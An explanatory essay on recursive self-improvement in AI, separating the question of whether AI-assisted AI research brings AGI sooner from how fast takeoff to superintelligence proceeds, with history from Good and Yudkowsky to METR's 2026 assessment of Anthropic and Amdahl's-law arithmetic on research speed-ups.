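# Recursive self-improvement as a route to AGI, and how it differs from takeoff after AGI

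## What is the difference between reaching AGI by self-improvement and taking off after AGI?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their successors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

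The first question is whether AI help with AI research brings AGI sooner, or even makes it reachable when human researchers alone would never have got there. The second is how takeoff, the progress from AGI to superintelligence, unfolds and how fast it goes, such as whether the next large advances after AGI take weeks or decades. Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other. For example, AI tools might cut years from the time needed to reach AGI, while progress beyond it is still slow.

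People confuse reaching AGI by self-improvement with taking off after AGI partly because both involve the same feedback loop, and partly because terms like "intelligence explosion" are used for both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and that could happen before or after AGI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That is a property of equations, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to literally happen.

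### What AI progress comes from

The model that Cunningham and colleagues build has two steps. Researchers improve algorithms, and developers then combine those algorithms with data and computing power ("compute") to train a more capable system. In symbols:

Ȧ = f(L, C, E, K, A)

C = g(A, T, D)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, A has doubled. A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, L is human research labour, C is the capability of AI systems and D is data.

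The other three letters stand for different uses of compute. Training compute (T) produces a model's final weights. Experimental compute (E) is used to test research ideas. Inference compute (K) runs finished models, including those working as researchers. These uses compete for chips, so a company that runs more models as researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

AI help enters through the C in the top line. Suppose a model proposes a change to the training procedure, writes the code and tests it on small networks, and the change cuts the compute needed for training by a tenth. The developer's next model, trained on the same chips, is somewhat more capable and finds the next improvement somewhat faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, in which efficiency raises capability and capability raises efficiency further. The loop's strength is how much capability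 rises when efficiency rises, multiplied by how much research speeds up when capability rises. That strength determines whether the loop could keep research accelerating with labour and compute fixed.

AI can also contribute to its own improvement by producing synthetic training data, helping to design chips, and earning money to pay for more compute. These routes differ greatly in speed. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the argument therefore concerns software.

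In the same equations, human labour (L) remains a necessary input while AI can do only part of the research, and a shortage of it can hold up everything else. Once AI can do all of the research, L no longer limits progress, but compute, data and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas still do. Evidence about how much AI helps a human team is therefore only indirect evidence about what AI would do without one.

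### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

The difference depends on how AGI is defined, as a recent finding about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year. AI accounted for most of the speed-up, and human researchers remained in control.

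The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement covers any technology that aids its own improvement. Computer chips, for example, have long powered the tools engineers use to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this definition fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Ord's definition is limited to AI but otherwise nearly as broad. It includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. One of his early examples is a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks.

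The strictest definition gives the opposite answer. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". METR's finding does not overturn that judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Favaro and Clark also describe a future of compounding efficiency gains in which humans still choose research directions and judge results. Ord would call that recursive self-improvement, but Favaro and Clark reserve the term "full recursive self-improvement" for a future in which AI systems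 build their successors.

A third family of definitions requires only that AI has made AI progress markedly faster. By that standard, the process has begun, at least at Anthropic. The company's safety policy includes a similar threshold, which is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. A company can therefore meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration without meeting its own test for recursive self-improvement.

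Acceleration can also be defined more strictly. A team that doubles its speed and stays there has gained a great deal, but it is no longer accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the disputed term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their rough calibration from September 2026, which predates METR's report, implied that such acceleration had not started, though the feedback appeared to be strengthening.

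Much of the public dispute over Anthropic's essay was of this kind. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the dispute, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, and contrasts this with observers who stressed that coding agents under human direction are far from agents that manage the entire endeavour. Both can be right. The word "self" is also ambiguous. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from a "hard" form, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. Reaching AGI by self-improvement requires only the easy form, because a model that helps build a wholly different successor brings AGI closer just as surely as one that rewrites its own code.

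### Where one question ends and the other starts

AGI is the dividing line between arrival and takeoff, so moving the definition of AGI moves progress from one side to the other.

One candidate for the line is full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do everything human AI researchers do, at no greater cost. Cunningham and colleagues use a closely related idea and note that regulation or slow adoption could lead companies to keep employing human researchers even after AI reaches that point. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, has used a much more demanding definition of AGI. It requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, accountancy and teaching as well as machine learning.

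The gap between automating AI research and matching the best experts in every field could be long. The sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, as of November 2026, AI as good as the best humans at AI research was a couple of months away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030 or earlier. If the forecast is right, someone who equates AGI with automated AI research will say that AGI arrives around the start of 2027 and that up to three years of takeoff follow. Someone who waits for the 90th-percentile standard will agree about the events but put most or all of those years before AGI, and will call them a striking case of self-improvement bringing AGI sooner.

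An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could therefore begin and end before AGI in the demanding sense. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, while fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. AI could thus far surpass human AI researchers and still miss the 90th-percentile mark in other fields. Full automation of AI research may also come before AGI in the sense of skilled human performance across nearly all cognitive work, because that standard is broad too.

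Reaching AGI, even by a demanding definition, would not necessarily mean that AI research was fully automated either. A system better than nine in ten machine-learning researchers might still fall short of the few whose judgement decides which projects a company pursues. It might also cost more to run than the people it would replace.

### Sooner, or only this way?

"Self-improvement will lead to AGI" can mean two things. The weak claim is that AGI arrives earlier than it would have without AI help. The strong claim is that human researchers would have stalled before reaching AGI without the feedback from AI improving AI.

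How much AI brings forward the date of AGI depends on when it starts to speed up research, as well as by how much. Suppose ten years of work remain at the unaided pace. If AI doubles the pace from today, AGI arrives in five years. If the doubling comes when half the work is done, AGI arrives in seven and a half. If AI multiplies the pace by ten, but only when one year of unaided work remains, it saves less than eleven months. A very large speed-up that comes late does little to change the date of AGI, though it would matter enormously for takeoff if it lasted. This is one reason a forecaster can expect a dramatic takeoff and still think self-improvement will have only a modest effect on when AGI arrives.

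What would make the strong claim true? The obvious candidate is that ideas get harder to find. In the growth model that Ord sets out, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, efficiency improves at the rate

Ȧ = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

where δ is productivity per researcher, λ (at most 1) reflects duplicated effort among people working at the same time, and β (above 0) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Hold the number of human researchers constant and growth slows down. It does not stop, however. The equation then gives A<sup>β</sup> = A₀<sup>β</sup> + βδL<sup>λ</sup>t, where A₀ is the starting level and t is time, and the right-hand side eventually passes any finite level. With β equal to 1, if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next takes two years and the tenth takes 512. Diminishing returns by themselves thus yield only the weak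 claim, although when "sooner" means sooner by five centuries the difference is academic.

A defender of the strong claim must identify an obstacle that AI labour can overcome and human labour cannot. Anthropic considers the possibility that good research judgement cannot come from scaling up compute and data, in which case further progress would require a new idea, such as a new architecture. If AI lacks that judgement, humans will have to supply the idea, so this obstacle does not support the strong claim. A shortage of researchers is a better candidate. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the population of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But such a workforce requires AI that can already do AI research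 at expert level. The strong claim is therefore easiest to defend under a demanding definition of AGI, and hardest under one that already counts automated AI research as AGI.

METR's finding supports the weak claim if higher benchmark scores are progress towards AGI. It gives almost no evidence about the strong claim, which concerns how far people would have got without the tools. Those people would still have made progress, because human-led research also benefits from growth in training compute, which can raise capabilities even when algorithms improve slowly.

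### Four ways the answers can combine

One possibility is that the feedback matters little before AGI and takeoff is slow. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes this case, and dates from a time when GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was a natural example of AI assistance. It argues that if junior-level coding were holding up AI research, laboratories would hire more junior coders, so automating that work should change little. Later, a large but finite number of human-level AIs at coding workstations would produce progress but probably no singularity. The near-term prediction has held up poorly, given what METR found at Anthropic, but the claim about human-level AI remains open. Slow takeoff also need not stop at the human level. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* holds that AGI might reach at least mild superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement.

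A fast takeoff does not require self-improvement before AGI. Human researchers could reach AGI by adding compute and improving algorithms themselves, with AI tools that save them only a little time. Once they succeeded, the number of available researchers would jump. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. I. J. Good's 1965 argument is of this kind, since it starts with a machine that already surpasses every human and infers an explosion from there. This scenario is still coherent, but it is no longer the likely path, because AI has already given researchers substantial help before AGI.

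*Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to fast takeoff. In this scenario, coding assistants make AI research much easier and AGI arrives years early, but the parts of the work that AI has not sped up then limit further progress. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a cleverer researcher does not necessarily make it finish sooner. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing far more code, which is a small version of the same effect. An AI reviewer may relieve that bottleneck. This scenario differs from the last in whether every later bottleneck can be relieved as easily.

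In the remaining combination, the feedback brings AGI forward and continues without a break afterward. According to Cotra, if the acceleration that METR measured compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If AI instead gave Anthropic a single, lasting increase in speed, AGI would still arrive earlier, but the measurement would not show how fast takeoff would be.

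## Where did the two questions come from, and how did they come apart?

The best-known early argument about self-improving machines concerns only what happens after AGI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good, a British statistician, called the result an "intelligence explosion".

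In Good's account, self-improvement, in which machines design better machines, begins only after humans have built an ultraintelligent machine that exceeds the ability of every human. He thought its designers would have to learn more about the brain or about thought, and he guessed that they would build it largely from artificial neural circuitry.

Even as an argument about takeoff, this is incomplete, because it does not show how much each machine would improve on the last. If the first machine is a better designer than the people who built it, it can improve on their best design, which is the machine itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. But if each gain is half as large as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, however many generations follow.

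Alan Turing had already written about both stages separately. Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that Turing estimated in 1950 that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, and proposed that they write a child's mind instead and educate it. That is a route to human-level AI, but the improvement comes mostly from human teachers. A year later, Turing predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human powers. Muehlhauser (2012) lists this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* among the earliest statements of the idea.

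Others set the threshold without reference to human ability. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought machines below a critical complexity could build only degenerate offspring, while those above it could build ever more complex ones. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected rapid evolution once programs had a "genuine capacity for self-improvement". If such a threshold lies well below human level, the explosion starts before AGI and produces it.

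### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned that possibility into a plan. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create nanotechnology.

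According to the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion later took place, the program would probably begin with "minimal intelligence" and reach human-equivalent reasoning or more over many rewrites. Self-rewriting is then the answer to both of the questions that Good and Turing had left separate, since the program would use it to reach AGI and then to continue past it.

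In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky set out the technologies and efforts needed to create a smarter-than-human intelligence, and assumed the method would be a seed AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he called an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely scenario, and his default scenario was a single seed AI becoming superintelligent.

Yudkowsky's picture allowed for a long, slow approach to human level, provided that the program eventually took over its own development. In another mailing-list message, on milestones for seed AI, he distinguished "weak" self-improvement, in which an already powerful outside process does the improving, from the strong kind, in which the system's own growing ability drives it. He warned that growth rates observed in the weak kind do not carry over to the strong kind. A seed AI might grow slower than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially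 later.

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky's colleagues Soares and Bensinger, explains why one might have expected a small program to improve itself into AGI. Deep learning did not work in 2003, and neither did much else, so it was reasonable to guess that progress required an understanding of intelligence, and that anyone who had it could then write a small, clean system and leave the rest of the work to it. Developers instead trained large, opaque neural networks without understanding intelligence in that sense. Such a network cannot simply read its own weights and rewrite them as a programmer rewrites code, but it can still help build a successor.

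### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber first described the Gödel machine, which gave self-rewriting a strict mathematical form. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, provided it can formally prove that the change is beneficial.

The machine starts with some initial program for acting in the world, and with a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's current code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, which is usually the total reward it can expect over its remaining lifetime. For a proposed rewrite *w*, the machine has to prove that

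E[U | switch to *w* now] > E[U | keep the present code and go on searching]

where E[U] is expected utility. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that switching now beats waiting, as well as that *w* beats the present code. Once the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher too.

This condition does not require any particular level of intelligence. The initial program can be very poor at its task, so self-improvement may begin far below human level. But the guarantee covers only the value of a change once the machine has proved it, not how long the search takes or whether it finds anything. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some beneficial changes may have no proof from the machine's axioms.

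Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine, mainly because of the search it requires. Yampolskiy classes it with brute-force methods, which in their pure form consider every possible string of code up to some length, and judges that approach computationally infeasible. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need some 40,000 years. Better search methods reduce the computation, but the machine also needs axioms from which it can prove that a change will help. AI researchers have no theory from which they could prove, for example, that a change to a training procedure will save a tenth of the compute, so they try the change on a small network and measure the result. Yampolskiy reports that two other researchers, Nivel and Thórisson, concluded that a self-programming system has to proceed by experiment, and recent self-modifying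 agents test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

### Can a weak system start the process?

Hall's 2007 paper starts from half a century of failed attempts to build AI that could keep improving itself. Every learning system that AI researchers had built had "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level, so they called the belief that such a system could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to success, but they stalled after seeming to work well at first.

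Yampolskiy's example of an optimising compiler shows how such a stall happens. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. If it is applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The gains stop because each pass makes the compiler faster at applying its existing optimisations but doesn't add new ones.

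Hall did not accept that self-improvement is a fallacy in general, and he cited science as a counterexample. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and can get stuck in a mistaken view, but the scientific community keeps learning, with no apparent upper bound. An AI that matched a human could in principle be copied to form such a community. On Hall's account, unlimited feedback can therefore begin only after people have built a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He concluded that any takeoff would be slower than others had imagined. Yampolskiy notes that some critics argued that a system needs more than human ability to start the process. If they were right, self-improvement could not be a route to AGI.

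Later events have supported Hall's view that human researchers with ever more compute would push AI up the scale, rather than a small program lifting itself there. But Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming turned out to be among the first skilled jobs in which AI helped substantially, including in AI research. Hall analysed when AI systems can improve themselves without limit, but said little about what a weaker system could do as an assistant to human scientists. Such a system can speed up their research even if it would stall within a week on its own.

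### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. They mainly disagreed about takeoff, and in particular about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, later published the debate as a book.

Yudkowsky thought that human intelligence is not hard to improve on, and that the improvement would come from a few fairly simple algorithms that could all be part of one system. Once that system applied its ability to its own design, each gain would help produce the next. He thought progress was then unlikely to be smooth and moderate. In a passage quoted on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he argues that such a soft takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns",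 because otherwise growth would either level off or accelerate sharply.

Hanson thinks human intelligence gets its power mostly from culture, the immense stock of tools, methods and specialised knowledge that many people have built up and trade with one another. In his view, AI would improve through many small contributions from across the economy, and no single system could easily get far ahead of the rest. There would therefore be no special level of ability at which self-improvement begins. But Hanson did not think growth would stay slow for ever. In a later book, he speculated that computer emulations of human brains would come first, and that within a few years of their arrival, other AI systems might double their own productivity in weeks.

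AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, became a test case. It learned from games against itself, without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and within days played far better than any human. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the view that accumulated culture holds back rapid gains, and added that reality had proved more extreme than his own position. Go has exact rules and every game has a clear result, so the lesson may not carry over to science or engineering. People at DeepMind, rather than the system itself, redesigned its learning algorithm, so AlphaGo Zero progressed very rapidly past human level in one domain without recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's strong sense.

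### Crossover

By 2012 people at Yudkowsky's own institute were placing the start of the explosion at human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond any human. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* likewise treats takeoff as the stretch from human level upwards, and offers a simple account of its speed:

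rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains why he expected optimisation power to grow during takeoff. Human-level AI would attract investment, and the system itself would at some point begin to supply much of the optimisation power, which he called the crossover. From then on, making the system more intelligent would also make it better at improving itself.

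Bostrom put the crossover within takeoff, but its definition does not require that. It compares human effort with AI effort, and AI could supply more than half of the effort in AI research while still lacking many other human skills. If the two efforts simply add up, they are equal at the crossover, and progress is twice as fast as it would be with humans alone. Anthropic would then be close to the crossover already, since METR found that it made roughly two years of progress in one. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the efforts add up. If people choose the experiments and AI writes the code, neither gets far without the other, and a doubled pace does not mean that AI supplied half of what mattered.

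### Mediocre self-improvers come first

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI self-improvement would be gradual. He said that an AI mediocre at improving AI would come before one that was great at it. Many people are trying to speed up AI research, and they would use the mediocre system as soon as it saved them time. Weaker systems would therefore have already sped up progress and changed the world by the time a great self-improver arrived. In Christiano's account, self-improvement begins well before AGI, as soon as AI is useful to researchers.

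One objection is that some abilities arrive all at once. For example, chimpanzees have almost the same genes as humans but no science. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers work on useful abilities directly and should see partial success first. The remaining disagreement is about whether research ability comes in degrees or depends on a missing ingredient, and the comparison with chimpanzees is not enough to settle it.

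Christiano returned to the matter in 2022, in a long comment on an essay by Soares and Bensinger. The essay replies to critics who thought that Yudkowsky's circle had wasted its time on self-improvement. According to Soares and Bensinger, the main point had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, which many people then denied. Whether a seed AI would be the first AGI had been secondary. They still endorsed the claim about takeoff, but had become much less sure that self-improvement would be the route to AGI. The past decade had taught them that humans might fumble their way to a very powerful AGI before it did much self-improvement.

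A reviewer of the essay objected that this rewrites history, because the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky's early texts support this objection. *The Plan to Singularity* assumes a seed AI as its method, and Soares and Bensinger themselves grant that seed AI was one of his top guesses before deep learning. Still, the case that very capable AI could improve itself does not depend on how people first built that AI.

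Christiano's comment accepted that AI would improve AI and disputed the idea of a critical threshold. He took Yudkowsky's picture to rest on a number, k, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to k further improvements, then one improvement from outside eventually yields

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements in all, as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the total is two, and at k = 0.9 it is ten. Above 1 the series has no limit. On the threshold picture, little happens until a single innovation pushes k past 1, and then takeoff is very quick. But the formula also shows that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still multiply what people achieve. Christiano went further and suggested that k would exceed 1 well before takeoff, with so much time between one improvement and the next that the acceleration would at first be slow by human standards.

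He also expected AI to become superhuman at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. He guessed that AI would surpass humans at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he called this guess made up. The whole acceleration would then take years, rather than decades or weeks.

Soares replied that his real disagreement with Christiano was not about self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, at which point its capabilities could jump even if it had never worked on its own design. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had in the past conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds, which would help explain how the two questions became entangled. A sudden jump in general ability and feedback through AI research are different mechanisms, and either can operate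 without the other.

Christiano predicted that AI that automates AI research would do recognisable programming and machine-learning work, with heavy human oversight. That fits METR's finding that human researchers at Anthropic remained in control. He also predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median guess was about a trillion. This second prediction is harder to check, because METR measured a single company and the value that AI creates for its users can differ greatly from what they pay for it.

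### From a program to a company

In this later debate, a company's whole research process, including its people, models, chips and code, improves itself, rather than a single program. Yampolskiy's 2015 category of "indirect" recursive improvement covers this, but he doubted that it counted as self-improvement while the human scientists remained unenhanced. Participants in *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* were still debating the same point about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Some people regard it as an early, partial case because it writes most of the code used to improve it.

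The shift in focus from seed AI to AI's role in a company's research made it possible to collect evidence before AGI. When Yampolskiy wrote, recursively self-improving software was purely theoretical and he knew of no working example, so nobody could measure how far a seed AI had got. A company's research yields data at every level of AI ability. An investigator can time the same task with and without AI, or measure how quickly the compute needed for a given result is falling. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model, for instance, tracks the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

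Researchers had to narrow the subject to make it measurable. Ord points out that many recent models track the efficiency of AI systems instead of their intelligence, which is much harder to quantify. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so Ord suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what these models describe. Good's argument was about machines that think better than their predecessors, not about a larger number of equally able researchers.

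The new data are also relevant to takeoff, though less directly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. Forethought uses this comparison to estimate whether progress would keep accelerating once AI systems do the research, but the figures come from years when humans did nearly all of it.

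## How can AI that is short of AGI speed up AI research?

An AI system that cannot do a researcher's whole job can still do parts of it. How much time this saves depends on how long the remaining parts take, and on whether researchers change the way they work once some parts take little effort.

### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that language models waste computation on attention, the step that relates each word of a text to the others. She thinks a "sparse" version that skips most comparisons would lose little accuracy. She writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and analyses the results. If the change works, her company combines it with many others in its next full training run, and the resulting model helps with the next round of ideas.

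Coding has traditionally been the slow part of this cycle. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, questioned eight researchers for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as equally important but much slower. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate at least half of their work. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

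Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that plentiful AI labour could also improve experiment design, remove subtle bugs and stop unpromising experiments early. During training, AI can shorten interruptions. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested settings one by one, traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally take two to three days.

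Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the cycle much more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts. A company could therefore save a lot of time even if no task had reached level 5.

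### The limit set by the remaining work

Take a project that needs 100 working days, with invented figures: 10 days for the idea and the plan, 50 for coding and debugging, 25 for waiting on experiments, and 15 for analysis. An AI tool makes coding 8 times faster and changes nothing else. Coding now takes 6.25 days and the project takes 56.25, so the whole runs

1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78

times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 50 days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.

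Amdahl's law, from computer science, limits how much a tool can speed up research when it helps with only part of the work. If the tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when the tool covers half the work, 10 when it covers 90 per cent and 100 when it covers 99 per cent. Extending the tool to more of the work can therefore matter more than improving it where it already helps. For example, a tool that makes 90 per cent of the work eight times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 4.7, more than any tool that covers only half the work could.

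In the example, faster coding raises the share of the project spent waiting for experiments from a quarter to 44 per cent. Doubling the coding speed again would save only about three days, whereas halving the wait for experiments would save more than twelve.

Faster text generation would shorten only a small part of a coding session. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington analysis of sessions with coding agents, found that the model spent 13.6 per cent of session time generating text. Running tools, such as tests, took 22.1 per cent. The remaining 64.3 per cent was time between the agent's answer and the person's next request, counting at most an hour of each pause. A model that generated text instantly would make these sessions only 1.16 times faster. People probably spend some of the time between requests on other things, such as meetings, but the agent is idle either way.

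Faster coding also does not shorten a full training run. Suppose 270 days of research lead up to a 90-day run. If the research goes 1.78 times faster, the total falls from 360 days to 242, so the whole cycle is about 1.5 times faster. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and by raising training efficiency so that a given level of capability needs a shorter run. Nobody knows how far either method can go.

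Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but automation can change the list. Epoch AI notes that AI systems doing research might not need to write memos summarising their results, as human researchers do, if they can communicate in other ways. People can also hand a task to AI after it becomes the bottleneck. When human code review began to slow Anthropic down, the company had Claude review proposed changes as well. In a retrospective test, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. It relieves human reviewers of some of the work but does not replace them.

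The same arithmetic applies to the improvements researchers find. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI helps to improve only one. If both parts initially use the same amount of compute, cutting one part's compute to zero only halves the total. Progress then comes in what they call a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to help with the other part too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easy targets are also close to a natural limit. For example, low-level code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve only twofold.

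### Faster coding and more code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a higher figure than 1.78 from what looks like the same starting point. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as before 2025. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up anything else. He inferred that each researcher's total output had risen by a factor of

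8<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.83

which is well above the ceiling of 2.

In the 100-day project, 8 is how many times faster people code, while in Kwa's calculation it is how many times more code they produce. If researchers kept doing the same kind of project, coding eight times faster would let them finish 1.78 projects in the time one used to take, so they would write 1.78 times as much code. To produce eight times as much, they must have changed what they do.

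Economists call such a change substitution. A researcher who once spent a week working out which of eight designs deserved a test can, when code is cheap, build all eight and see which works best. Code has then taken the place of some of the thinking (at the price of more computation for experiments). Kwa's formula allows for this. It treats research output as

Y = c<sup>β</sup>n<sup>1−β</sup>

where c is the amount of code, n is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If n stays the same and c rises eightfold, output rises by 8<sup>β</sup>.

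A more general formula covers both calculations. Let g be the speed-up of coding per hour, and let σ measure how readily code can replace other work. When people divide their time in the best way, their uplift is

U = [βg<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

When σ is 0, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula gives g<sup>β</sup>, Kwa's simple case. When σ is above 1, either kind of work can easily replace the other. The table shows the results if coding took up half of the working time before AI.

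| Ease of substitution (σ) | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster per hour | Uplift if people produce 8 times as much code | Share of time then spent coding, in the case of 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | impossible | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 83% |

Without knowing σ, we therefore learn little about total output from how fast coding goes, but much more from how much code people produce. Suppose they produce eight times as much. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become much faster (about 23 times faster at a σ of 0.5), which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because people move most of their hours into coding. These effects nearly cancel, so total output is similar in both cases. That is partly luck, because they cancel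 best when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

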